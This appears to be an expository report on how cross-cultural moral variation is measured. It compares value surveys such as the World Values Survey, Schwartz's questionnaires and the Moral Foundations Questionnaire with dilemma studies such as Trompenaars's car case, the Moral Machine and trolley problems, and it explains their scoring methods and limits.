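# Value surveys and moral judgements as measures of moral variation across cultures

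## Stated values and judgements of particular cases

Cross-cultural research on morality compares what people in different societies consider right, wrong or worth living by. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, which use two main kinds of question. Researchers may ask people how important a general aim such as honesty or obedience is, as they do in parts of the World Values Survey and similar opinion studies. Or they may describe a situation and ask people to judge it, as they did in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

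Value surveys and judgements of particular cases can give different results. People in two countries can rate honesty equally highly, yet those in one may approve of a lie that those in the other condemn. How much moralities appear to differ therefore depends partly on how they are measured. This matters in practice because researchers now assess language models by how closely their answers match those of human populations in the same surveys.

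### From general aims to particular acts

A stated value is a person's own report of how important a general aim or principle is. Schwartz (2023), the psychologist who designed the values questionnaire in the European Social Survey, describes values as "deeply rooted, abstract orientations" that guide people's opinions and actions. A respondent can report a value without thinking of any particular situation.

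A justifiability rating applies to a type of act. Interviewers for the World Values Survey read out a list of actions and ask whether each can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between. One item, reproduced in QoG's *Justifiable*, is "someone accepting a bribe in the course of their duties". The item does not specify the size of the bribe, the official's wages or what the briber wanted.

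A case judgement is a person's verdict on what is right, wrong or permissible in one described situation. A dilemma is a case in which every option violates something the person judging may care about. A vignette is a short case whose details the researcher varies to see which of them change the judgement. Behaviour is what people do when they face an actual choice.

These four kinds of evidence run from abstract to concrete, because each supplies something that respondents had to imagine in the one before. People rating the importance of honesty have to think of the acts it covers. If they rate lying instead, the act is given, but they must still imagine the liar, the victim and the stakes. A described case specifies those too, but respondents don't feel the pressure of a real situation.

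A case judgement is still a self-report about an imaginary event, and the answer has no consequences for anyone. Comparing stated values with case judgements therefore means comparing a report of a general commitment with a verdict on one case, not comparing what people say with what they do. Stouffer and Toby (1951), in *Role Conflict and Personality*, treated the answers to their hypothetical situations as students' reports of what they owed to whom.

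### Honesty against loyalty to a friend, in four forms

Take a single matter through the series: what to do when honesty and loyalty to a friend pull apart.

Surveys that ask people to rate the importance of values hardly address conflicts between honesty and loyalty. The European Social Survey's questionnaire, in the version that GESIS documents, describes an imaginary person with the sentence "It is important to him/her to be loyal to his/her friends" and asks respondents how much that person resembles them. Schwartz's longer list of values includes both "honest" and "loyal", which are next to each other on his circular map of values, redrawn by Common Cause Foundation (2023). Neighbouring values on the circle tend to go together, while people who stress one type of value tend to play down the type on the opposite side. Honesty and loyalty therefore seem compatible in these ratings, and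 a respondent can give both the top mark without having to choose between them.

The justifiability rating comes closer to a judgement of a particular case but still isn't one. The World Values Survey once asked about lying, and IHSN's *Justifiable* (2021) gives the item's wording as "Lying in your own interest". On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always), 11,493 of 22,125 people, or 51.9%, chose 1. IHSN's *justifiable* shows that about 17% chose 6 or higher. These figures are based on raw counts of cases, not population estimates, and only those 22,125 of the roughly 257,600 records for 1981 to 2008 contain a valid answer.

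The words "own interest" in this item confound dishonesty with selfishness. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) points out that research on dishonesty typically has this problem. Someone who condemns selfish lies but approves of a lie that shields a friend cannot express that approval in their answer. Such people may well be common. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, found that participants saw people who lied to benefit others as more moral than people who told the truth. The 51.9% who answered "never" is therefore not a measure of how many people would refuse to lie for a friend.

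Researchers can present the conflict directly by describing a case. The best-known case comes from Stouffer and Toby. Trompenaars (1997), in *Riding the Waves of Culture*, put it to people in many countries. You are riding in a car driven by a close friend, who hits a pedestrian while going at least 35 miles per hour in a 20 zone. There are no witnesses, and his lawyer says that if you testify under oath that he was going 20, it may save him from serious consequences. Respondents say whether the friend has a definite right, some right or no right to expect this, and what they would do. Trompenaars counted respondents as "universalist", meaning on the side of the general rule, if they saw no right, or if they saw some right but would still refuse to testify.

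The share ran from 32% in Venezuela to 97% in Switzerland. Trompenaars also used two companion cases. In one, a journalist must review a friend's bad restaurant. In the other, a doctor working for an insurer has small doubts about the health of a friend who wants more insurance. The table gives the percentage of respondents who sided with the rule in ten of the countries that appear in all three sets of results.

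| Country | Car and pedestrian | Restaurant review | Insurance doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| USA | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Ireland | 92 | 57 | 70 |
| UK | 91 | 58 | 60 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| France | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Russia | 44 | 47 | 29 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |

American and Chinese respondents differ by 46 percentage points in the car case, 16 in the restaurant case and not at all in the doctor case. British respondents side with the rule more often than French respondents on testimony in the car case, but less often on reviews in the restaurant case. Trompenaars suspects that Japanese and Indonesian respondents read the doctor's problem as loyalty to one's company against loyalty to an outsider, which would make it a different conflict from the one intended. His respondents included managers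 and people in his business workshops, so the percentages do not describe national populations. The differences between cases also make it rash to treat any one of the three columns as a measure of a country's general preference for rules over friends.

The scoring also merges a moral verdict (what right does he have?) with a prediction (what would you do?), and the two can differ. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* reports that Chinese four- and five-year-olds' actual lying was unrelated to their moral evaluation of lying, but correlated with their predicted lying when the lie benefited both sides. Preschoolers are very different from managers, but the result is a reason to keep the two questions separate.

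To study conduct, researchers have to stage the conflict. Marion (2023) had students work in pairs and faked a theft in the next office. One member of each pair then claimed to have been in the room the whole time, which the other knew was false. When the suspect was a friend, 41% backed the alibi, compared with 18% when the suspect was a stranger. *A novel paradigm for examining alibi corroboration and evidence interaction* (Kienzle and Levett, 2018), a study of 268 students, also found that friends were more willing than strangers to corroborate an alibi.

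This looks like a real-life version of the car dilemma, but with the important difference that the respondent in the dilemma knows the friend is guilty. Marion's witnesses who lied did so more often because they trusted that the suspect was innocent, so some of the 41% may have thought they were helping to establish the truth.

Other evidence on conduct points the opposite way. Across seven studies in three countries with 7,566 participants, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found no credible evidence that commitment to another individual made people more dishonest. The overall effect was tiny (a standardised difference of 0.04), although stronger in the Mexican study. This may be because ties that an experimenter creates influence people less than existing friendships do.

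Few data on conduct are comparable across many societies, and those that exist test something slightly different. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used a dice game at up to 15 field sites. In one version, a player divides 30 coins between a cup for someone from the local community and a cup for a distant person of the same religion. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and rolls a two-outcome die. One outcome sends the coin to the chosen cup and the other to the opposite cup. Nobody else knows which cup the player picked, so cheating is easy. Honest play should put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so a systematic shortfall in the distant cup shows that players broke the rules to favour the local person. The method detects cheating from the pattern of many rolls, but cannot show whether a particular player cheated on a particular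 coin.

Judgements and conduct can move in opposite directions. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children* reviews studies in which children, as they grow older, judge lies that cover up their own group's wrongdoing more favourably. Yet when Fu and colleagues tempted classes of Chinese schoolchildren aged 7 to 11 to cheat in a competition and then questioned the children privately, most confessed. Judgements also depend on whether the person judging is involved. According to Newswise, Angus Hildreth and Cameron Anderson found that people who deceive out of loyalty feel that they are acting ethically, while outsiders call the same acts wrong. A survey respondent who reads about a friend in a car is somewhere between the two.

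### What people desire and what they think desirable

So far this report has used "value" both for what a person wants in life (the desired) and for what a person thinks one ought to want (the desirable). The psychologist Vauclair bases her critique of value surveys on this distinction in *Measuring cultural values at the individual-level*. She illustrates it with an example from Geert Hofstede, a pioneer of national culture scores. Someone may care a good deal about money, because a decent life requires some, and still think it wrong to make wealth a guiding principle.

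Some questionnaires on "values" ask about the desired, and others ask about the desirable. The Schwartz Value Survey asks about the desired with the question "What values are important to ME as guiding principles in MY life?" The World Values Survey asks about the desirable when it asks which qualities children should learn at home, an item quoted in IFFS's *Inglehart's values*. The loyalty scale in *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* also concerns the desirable, since respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "betraying friends is wrong". So do justifiability ratings.

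Vauclair points out that Schwartz defines values as "desirable transsituational goals", but the survey asks what matters to the respondent personally. A high rating for "pleasure" may mean that the person has absorbed a social ideal (the desirable) or only that they find pleasure pleasant (the desired). She also distinguishes a person's own values from those of the group, which gives four combinations. When Ronald Fischer asked people in ten countries to rate each value for most people in their country of birth, the country averages had a correlation of only 0.28 with the averages of people's ratings for themselves, or 7.84% shared variance. This result compares self with others and does not directly test the difference between desired and desirable. Vauclair offered an argument and proposed questions about that difference, but no cross-cultural data. She also concedes that respondents might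 mark "important" and "right" in the same way, and suggests asking instead how guilty they would feel after violating a value.

Comparisons between value surveys and moral judgements can confuse two differences between the questions. Suppose people in a country rate honesty as very important to them but say that the friend in the car has a right to their false testimony. Their answers may differ because the first question is abstract and the second is concrete. But the first also asks what they want for themselves, while the second asks what is owed to a friend, and that difference alone could explain the mismatch. To isolate the effect of concreteness, a study would have to ask both questions about what people want for themselves, or both about what is owed to a friend.

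### Kinds of moral variation

"Moral variation" is also several things, and the methods are not equally good at finding each of them.

Populations may differ in how strongly they hold a value, which importance ratings are designed to measure. They may also differ in how they rank values. For example, people in two countries may prize both honesty and loyalty but give up different ones when the two conflict. Ratings can show a ranking indirectly if respondents do not rate everything near the top. A dilemma shows it directly, but only for that case.

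People may also disagree about what counts as a moral matter. One person sees a kind review of a friend's restaurant as a breach of duty to readers, while another sees it as ordinary good manners. Justifiability ratings don't capture this difference. Some respondents who say that homosexuality can "always be justified" approve of it, while others think there is nothing to justify.

People also differ in how the facts of a case affect their judgement. Trompenaars reports from his workshops that people who side with the rule feel less obliged to help the driver the worse the pedestrian's injuries are, because a grave injury shows why the law matters. People who side with the friend feel more obliged, because he is now in serious trouble. This is an observation from discussions, not a measured effect, but the role of intention has been better studied. An online essay, *Moral intuitions are surprisingly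 variable*, summarises work by Barrett and colleagues, who presented people in ten societies with stories in which the harm was the same and only the intention differed. People in Los Angeles judged deliberate harm much more severely than accidental harm, while people in one Fijian society judged by the outcome alone. Asking people to rate how important it is to avoid harming others would not reveal this difference.

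Finally, people may differ over whom a rule protects. "Do not lie" can cover everyone, or it can be something one owes to friends above all, in which case lying to a court on a friend's behalf breaks it less than lying to the friend would. One task isolates this difference. In *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, respondents imagine a business deal with a friend who either lies or is honest, and then an identical deal with a stranger. They can pay to reward honesty or to punish the lie. The score is

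(reward friend − punish friend) − (reward stranger − punish stranger).

Suppose someone would pay 60 to reward an honest friend and 10 to punish a lying one, a difference of 50, but 40 and 30 for a stranger, a difference of 10. That person scores 50 − 10 = 40. Someone who treats friends and strangers alike scores zero, regardless of how much they value honesty. An earlier study with this task found higher scores in Singapore than in the United States. The researchers call the score "loyalty/nepotism", which leaves open whether a high score is a virtue.

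### Three possible relations between surveys and cases

This section examines whether value surveys understate how much morality varies. They might, because hardly anyone disowns honesty or loyalty, yet countries' responses to the car dilemma span 65 percentage points. The essay on moral intuitions uses the same dilemma to argue that philosophers who appeal to what "nearly everyone" agrees on have looked at too few cultures.

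The spread alone does not establish the claim. Researchers choose dilemmas because they divide people, and a dilemma about a friend who had parked badly would probably divide them less. Percentages choosing an option and average ratings on a scale also have no common unit, so they must be converted to the same measure before anyone can say which varies more. A common choice is the between-country share of variance, which is the fraction of the variation among respondents that their country accounts for. Surveys also have an advantage, which Vauclair stresses. Values are not tied to particular situations, so it is easier to ask about the same thing everywhere, whereas a courtroom oath or an insurance medical may mean different things in different places.

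Surveys might also overstate variation if people in two countries use a rating scale differently but would judge the same cases alike. Or the two methods might find different kinds of variation. Surveys might show how strongly people hold a value, for example, while case judgements show which facts they consider relevant and whom they think a rule covers. Asking the same people both kinds of question about the same matter could help distinguish these possibilities. If surveys understate variation, country should explain a larger share of the differences in case judgements than in stated values. If surveys overstate it, country should explain a smaller share. If the methods find different kinds of variation, the shares could be about equal, but the countries would rank differently on the two measures.

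## How value surveys produce country scores

A country's score on a value survey is an average of individual answers, usually after some adjustment. The adjustment can change which of two countries appears to care more about something. Researchers adjust answers differently for three widely used instruments: the World Values Survey, Schwartz's questionnaires, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

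### The World Values Survey and its cultural map

The first seven waves of the World Values Survey ran from 1981 to 2022. In each wave, research teams interview a new sample of adults in every participating country, so the data can show changes in a population but not in individuals. The teams aim for probability samples, in which people are selected at random. They also supply weights to correct small imbalances in age, sex, education and place of residence.

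One of the justifiability items is simply "divorce", and a country's score on it is the mean answer on the scale from 1 to 10. To combine this with answers on other scales, researchers can convert it to a range from 0 to 1:

score = (mean answer − 1) / 9

Canada's score for homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020, or from roughly 5.4 to 7.7 on the original 1-to-10 scale. But a mean doesn't show how divided a country is. If half the respondents choose 1 and half choose 10, the mean is 5.5, the same as if half chose 5 and half chose 6.

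Other items produce percentages. In one, respondents choose from a list up to five qualities that children should learn at home, and a country's score for obedience is the percentage who choose it. Because respondents can choose only five, the question gives some information about their priorities that separate ratings of each quality would not.

The survey's cultural map combines ten measures of this sort into a position on two axes. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built it with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and combines the importance of God, the qualities people want in children, the justifiability of abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and combines political priorities, happiness,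 the justifiability of homosexuality, signing petitions and trust in other people. Only two of the ten measures are justifiability ratings, and happiness isn't a moral view. Two countries can therefore be some distance apart on the map for reasons that have little to do with what their people think is right or wrong.

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, criticises the four-item index of political priorities. Respondents choose among goals for their country, such as "fighting rising prices", and researchers infer their personal values from the answers, but those answers also depend on current conditions. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" and found that the number of people counted as materialists changed substantially. In Israeli data, the people keenest on giving citizens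 more say in government held conservative values, although the index treats this answer as a sign of the opposite outlook. Schwartz suspects that they were simply angry with the government of the day. These examples are one reason to prefer abstract questions, since answers to concrete ones may reflect passing circumstances as well as lasting commitments.

### Schwartz's questionnaires and centring

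Schwartz's original questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents rate each value from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Researchers average related items to score ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism means concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence means concern for the people one deals with personally.

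The benevolence score combines "helpful", "honest", "forgiving", "loyal" and "responsible". A country that puts loyalty first can therefore have the same score as one that puts honesty first, even though the two values conflict in the car dilemma.

People with little schooling had difficulty with this task, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the European Social Survey adopted a 21-item version. Respondents read short portraits of imaginary people, such as "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people," and choose one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Individuals' scores on the old and new questionnaires correlate only moderately. Among Israeli students, the correlation was 0.67 for security and 0.44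 for conformity.

People also differ in how freely they give high ratings. To correct for this, GESIS recommends centring the scores when comparing people or groups:

centred score = rating − the respondent's mean rating across all items

A hypothetical questionnaire has only four portraits, one each for benevolence, security, achievement and power, and an answer of 6 means "very much like me". Two people answer it as follows.

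| | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's ratings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Anna's centred scores | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben's ratings | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben's centred scores | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Anna gives benevolence the higher rating, but Ben has the higher centred score because he rates it further above his own average. If everyone in one country answered like Anna and everyone in another like Ben, centring the data would reverse which country scored higher on benevolence.

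Centring removes whatever raises or lowers all of a person's answers by the same amount. Borg and Bardi note in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that researchers usually discard this component as response style, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement. But people can also sincerely rate everything high. Suppose Clara gives every portrait a 6 because she cares deeply about all the values described, while David gives every portrait a 1 because he cares about none of them. Centring gives both of them a score of zero on every value. If two countries differed in this way, centring would hide the difference from anyone studying how strongly people hold their values.

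Centred scores also sum to zero across the items, so a person's score on one item can't rise without scores on others falling. If a population came to care more about nature and no less about anything else, its centred scores for the other items would still fall slightly.

Schwartz accepts these costs because he thinks trade-offs between values guide behaviour, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the others. However, the standard questionnaires don't measure this directly. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of personal values* that respondents rate the values independently and researchers derive the priorities afterwards. Anna's scores of +1 for benevolence and −1 for power suggest that she would choose benevolence, but she didn't have to choose between them on the questionnaire.

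Some analyses don't need the centring correction. Borg and Bardi found that Schwartz's circle of values also appears in raw ratings, though centring makes it neater. Schwartz's later questionnaire distinguishes 19 values, and its manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

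Researchers often use a separate set of scores to describe societies rather than the average person in them. *A 21st Century Assessment of Values across the Global Workforce* reports scores for 50 societies on seven dimensions, including hierarchy, harmony and egalitarianism. The respondents were business managers and professionals, so the scores describe a particular class of people in each society.

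### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Schwartz's values include many that are not especially moral, such as pleasure and excitement. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire deals with morality more directly. It is based on the theory that cultures build their moralities on a small set of widely shared intuitions. Its first version covers five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

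Half of the 30 items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire concern what people consider relevant when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". The other half are statements to agree or disagree with, such as the purity item "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." Respondents answer both kinds on a scale from 0 to 5.

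Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) It has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match people's contributions). Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). A typical loyalty item is "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country." The simplest score for a foundation is the mean of its six items.

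Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance questions because they made the scores less consistent and confused some researchers. Dropping them may have improved the measurement, but they were the part of the survey that came closest to asking people what they count as a moral matter.

The loyalty items are about country, community and sports teams, and none mentions friends. Honesty has no foundation of its own, and the item closest to it, about feeling good when cheaters get caught, belongs to proportionality. A high loyalty score is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would lie in court for a friend.

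Country scores from the second version come from 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. Atari and colleagues recruited them through commercial panels and aimed for a balance of ages, sexes and political views. They estimated the country averages with a statistical model that allows some items to work differently across countries. They advise caution in comparing countries on purity.

An earlier comparison using the first version found only small differences between Eastern and Western respondents, mainly a stronger concern for loyalty and purity in the East. Morality may vary more than these results suggest, because all the participants answered in English on a Western academic website, and Atari and colleagues think they were probably not representative of their regions.

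### What surveys do well

The World Values Survey and the European Social Survey use probability sampling, so researchers can generalise from the respondents to the population and calculate a margin of error. They can't do this with business people in Trompenaars's workshops or with volunteers on a website. Not all surveys that use ratings have this advantage. Much of the evidence from Schwartz's original questionnaire, for example, comes from teachers and students.

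Ratings are also quick to collect. Schwartz estimated that people would need five or six minutes to rate all 21 portraits, so the portraits can be included in a long interview about other subjects. Researchers can then relate people's values to their income, religion or vote.

A justifiability item can be a single word, whereas a dilemma needs characters, a setting and stakes that make sense in every country. Surveys can therefore cover topics for which nobody has written a suitable dilemma. For example, an interviewer can ask people how much they want children to learn thrift, but it isn't obvious what dilemma would reveal this.

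Perhaps the greatest advantage of value surveys is that they are repeated, provided that the questions stay the same, which is hard to sustain. The combined World Values Survey file contains 1,011 items, most of which appeared in only a minority of waves. The European Social Survey moved to a shorter values scale in its 2025–26 round, which made its series somewhat less continuous.

### Value change from 1981 to 2022

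Repeating a survey lets researchers measure how values change over time. Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift* summarises a study that examined whether globalisation had made countries' values more alike. The researchers used 40 value questions that had appeared in all seven waves of the World Values Survey, with answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice.

The researchers converted every answer to a 0-to-1 scale and calculated each country's mean in each wave. For each question, they then took the standard deviation of the country means, which measures how far apart the countries are and rises as they diverge. As a second measure, they calculated how far each country was from the global median on each question and averaged the distances.

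Countries had moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The average change was modest, with the standard deviation growing by about 0.004 per wave, which would add up to roughly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale over the whole period. Countries diverged much more on some questions, especially the justifiability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and the importance of obedience in children. The standard deviation grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

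These questions all concern how far individuals may live as they choose. People in rich Western countries became much more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed fairly stable. Some countries moved in opposite directions. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. Anyone who saw only the first surveys would have thought the two countries were similar on this point.

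The divergence could appear simply because the survey has added more varied countries over time. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries had also moved apart since the 1990s, but there was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s, which fits the wider pattern of slowing divergence.

Some of the later divergence could also come from the scale itself. If almost every country's average is close to "never justifiable", the averages cannot differ much. Strong and very strong disapproval may get the same score at that end of the scale, so some differences between countries may show up only when their averages move away from it.

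The researchers also found that the values of neighbouring countries had become more alike even as values diverged worldwide. Richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa, so wealth alone does not explain the pattern.

### A similar order of values in most countries

Disagreement about divorce or euthanasia can grow while people still broadly agree about general aims. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how people in 63 nations ranked the ten basic values. Benevolence usually came first, followed by self-direction and universalism. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle, and stimulation, tradition and power were at the bottom.

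Schwartz and Bardi measured the agreement by correlating each sample's ten averages with those of the other samples. A correlation of 1 would mean two profiles had exactly the same shape. The mean correlation was 0.92 for samples that roughly represented 13 nations or parts of them, 0.90 for schoolteachers in 56 nations and 0.91 for students in 54. The 13 samples were a mixed group, including factory workers in Shanghai and employed White people in one South African town, so the similar results for teachers and students are reassuring.

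Schwartz and Bardi centred the averages to adjust for national differences in the use of the scale. This cannot have produced the agreement, because it shifts all ten of a sample's averages by the same amount and leaves the correlations unchanged. The order of the values also doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of items. When Schwartz and Bardi randomly divided the items for each value into two sets, the resulting profiles had an average correlation of 0.82, after a correction for the shorter questionnaires.

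African samples fitted the common order less well, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African respondents put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Respondents in some of these samples did not distinguish clearly between all ten values, so unreliable answers may partly explain the poorer fit. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the African samples agreed closely with one another, with mean correlations of 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students.

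Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this order of values is so widespread because every society has to teach its members to cooperate with those around them. They consider this explanation plausible, but their data don't prove it.

Groups can differ even when their value profiles are highly correlated. The average profiles of teachers and students had a correlation of 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. A correlation compares the shapes of two profiles, and much of the similarity in shape comes from the large gap between benevolence at the top and power at the bottom. Two countries can share that gap and still disagree about how much conformity matters.

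## How dilemma studies measure moral judgement across countries

Researchers present the same case to people in each country to find out whether people in countries with similar value rankings also judge cases similarly. Many also vary the facts of the case, because a verdict alone doesn't show which facts people based it on.

### Changing one detail at a time

Trompenaars had the impression that a worse injury to the pedestrian made some people less willing to help the driver and others more willing. A vignette experiment could test this. Researchers would write two versions of the car dilemma that differ only in the injury, say a broken arm in one and a fatal injury in the other, and give each respondent one version at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the injury is the reason. The size of the difference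 is the weight that respondents give to that detail:

weight of a detail = average judgement with the detail − average judgement without it

Suppose 70% of people in one country refuse to testify when the pedestrian breaks an arm and 85% refuse when he dies, while in another country the figures are 50% and 40%. A fatal injury then has a weight of +15 percentage points in the first country and −10 in the second.

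People in the first invented country side with the rule more often in both versions, which is a difference in level. They also respond to the injury in the opposite way from people in the second, which is a difference in weight. A real study might find similar weights everywhere but very different levels, or the reverse. Weights are usually safer to compare because the subtraction, like centring, cancels habits such as rating harshly.

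Some researchers show every version of a dilemma to every respondent. This requires fewer people, but respondents can see what has changed and may adjust their answers to match what they think the researcher expects.

### Nine attributes in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that varies many details of a dilemma at once. Visitors see pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

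Each group contains one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a girl, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each of six attributes (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), and one is entirely random. The program also randomises three other attributes: which group the car will hit if it stays on course, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

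Because the program combines attributes at random, the researchers can estimate the weight of each one by averaging over the others:

weight of an attribute = P(respondents spare characters who have it) − P(respondents spare characters who lack it)

The estimate for being young rather than old is 0.49, which is the probability that respondents spared the younger group minus the probability that they spared the older one. Respondents had to spare one of the two groups, so the probabilities add up to 1 and must be 0.745 and 0.255. Respondents therefore saved the younger group about three times out of four. Like a mean survey score, the estimate doesn't show how divided people are. It would be zero if nobody cared about age, but also if half the respondents always saved the young and half always saved the old.

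Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine weights separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar results. This produced a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some places with French influence). Respondents in the Eastern cluster gave less weight to youth. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and physically fit characters. The preference for pedestrians who crossed legally hardly differed between clusters.

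The clusters don't show how far apart the countries are. Before grouping them, the researchers standardised the weights so that all nine attributes counted equally. An attribute on which countries barely differed could therefore affect the grouping as much as one on which they differed a lot. Some of the variation is a matter of degree. For example, respondents in nearly all countries favoured female characters, but by different margins.

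The results partly agree with those of value surveys. The clusters broadly resemble the regions on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. Countries whose answers to the World Values Survey were closer to those of the United States also tended to make choices closer to American ones in the Moral Machine (rank correlation 0.49 across 72 countries). With a correlation of this size, many countries could still resemble the United States much more on one measure than on the other.

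### The same order of cases, at different levels

The Moral Machine website also offered three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five from a runaway railway car. In Switch, a man can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the car stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the man can stop the car only by pushing a large person into its path.

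Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, analysed the answers of people who had responded to all three versions, in countries with at least 200 such people. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Support followed this order in all 42 countries.

The levels varied considerably. Americans endorsed sacrifice much more often than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern countries, so earlier studies that compared only these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West. Some weights varied more than others. The gap between Switch and Loop looked similar wherever the sample was large, while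 the gap between Loop and Footbridge differed more from country to country.

Awad and colleagues found that people endorsed sacrifice more often in countries where it is easier to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. They suggest that endorsing sacrifice makes people seem untrustworthy, and that those who can't easily replace their friends have more to lose. But the evidence for this impression comes from Western countries, where new friends are relatively easy to find. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

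The researchers also think that basic cognitive processes, rather than cultural norms, explain why the order is the same everywhere. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. The respondents were mostly young, educated internet users, who might agree because they have similar backgrounds. Such backgrounds don't seem necessary for accepting sacrifice, though, since *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance in trolley problems among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

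Switch and Footbridge differ in more than one detail, which makes it hard to tell what causes the gap. In Footbridge, the man uses physical force on the victim and uses the victim's death as a means of saving the others. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes how researchers separated these details by writing modified versions of the cases. People found the harm least acceptable when it was both intended and involved personal force.

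This finding raises the question of whether force matters more when the death is a means than when it is a side effect. Suppose using force lowers the average acceptability rating by 2 points when the death is a means, but by 0.5 points when it is a side effect. The interaction, which is the additional effect of combining force with death as a means, is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points.

Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in 45 countries, using ratings from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 9 ("completely acceptable"). Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. The interaction appeared in the Western group, but the evidence from the other two was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded. They found no strong association between the judgements and how individualistic or collectivistic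 people were.

A University of Waikato press release, *Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* (2022), gives the total sample as 27,502 people and claims that there was no cultural variation in responses to the dilemma. The results don't justify this claim, because inconclusive evidence of an effect in some regions doesn't show that people everywhere judge alike. They do support the conclusion that people in very different places find it worse to kill someone with physical force than without it.

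### How much intention matters

The weight people give to intention varies more across societies than the weight they give to force seems to. Barrett and colleagues reported the contrast between Los Angeles and a Fijian society in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016). Awad and colleagues cite this study when they note that people in some small-scale societies judge deliberate and accidental wrongs alike.

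*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge by acts and outcomes alone in some contexts, so judging this way doesn't mean that people in those societies don't care about intentions at all. Cultures may differ mainly in the contexts where people judge this way.

In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe how Malagasy people take intention into account when they reason about various wrongs, including when they judge who is to blame for incest. But they treat blame as separate from the threat that incest poses to society. They expect catastrophe to follow incest even if the couple did not know they were related, and they hold the whole community responsible for repairing the damage. A researcher who asked only about incest might therefore have wrongly concluded that intention had no weight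 in Madagascar.

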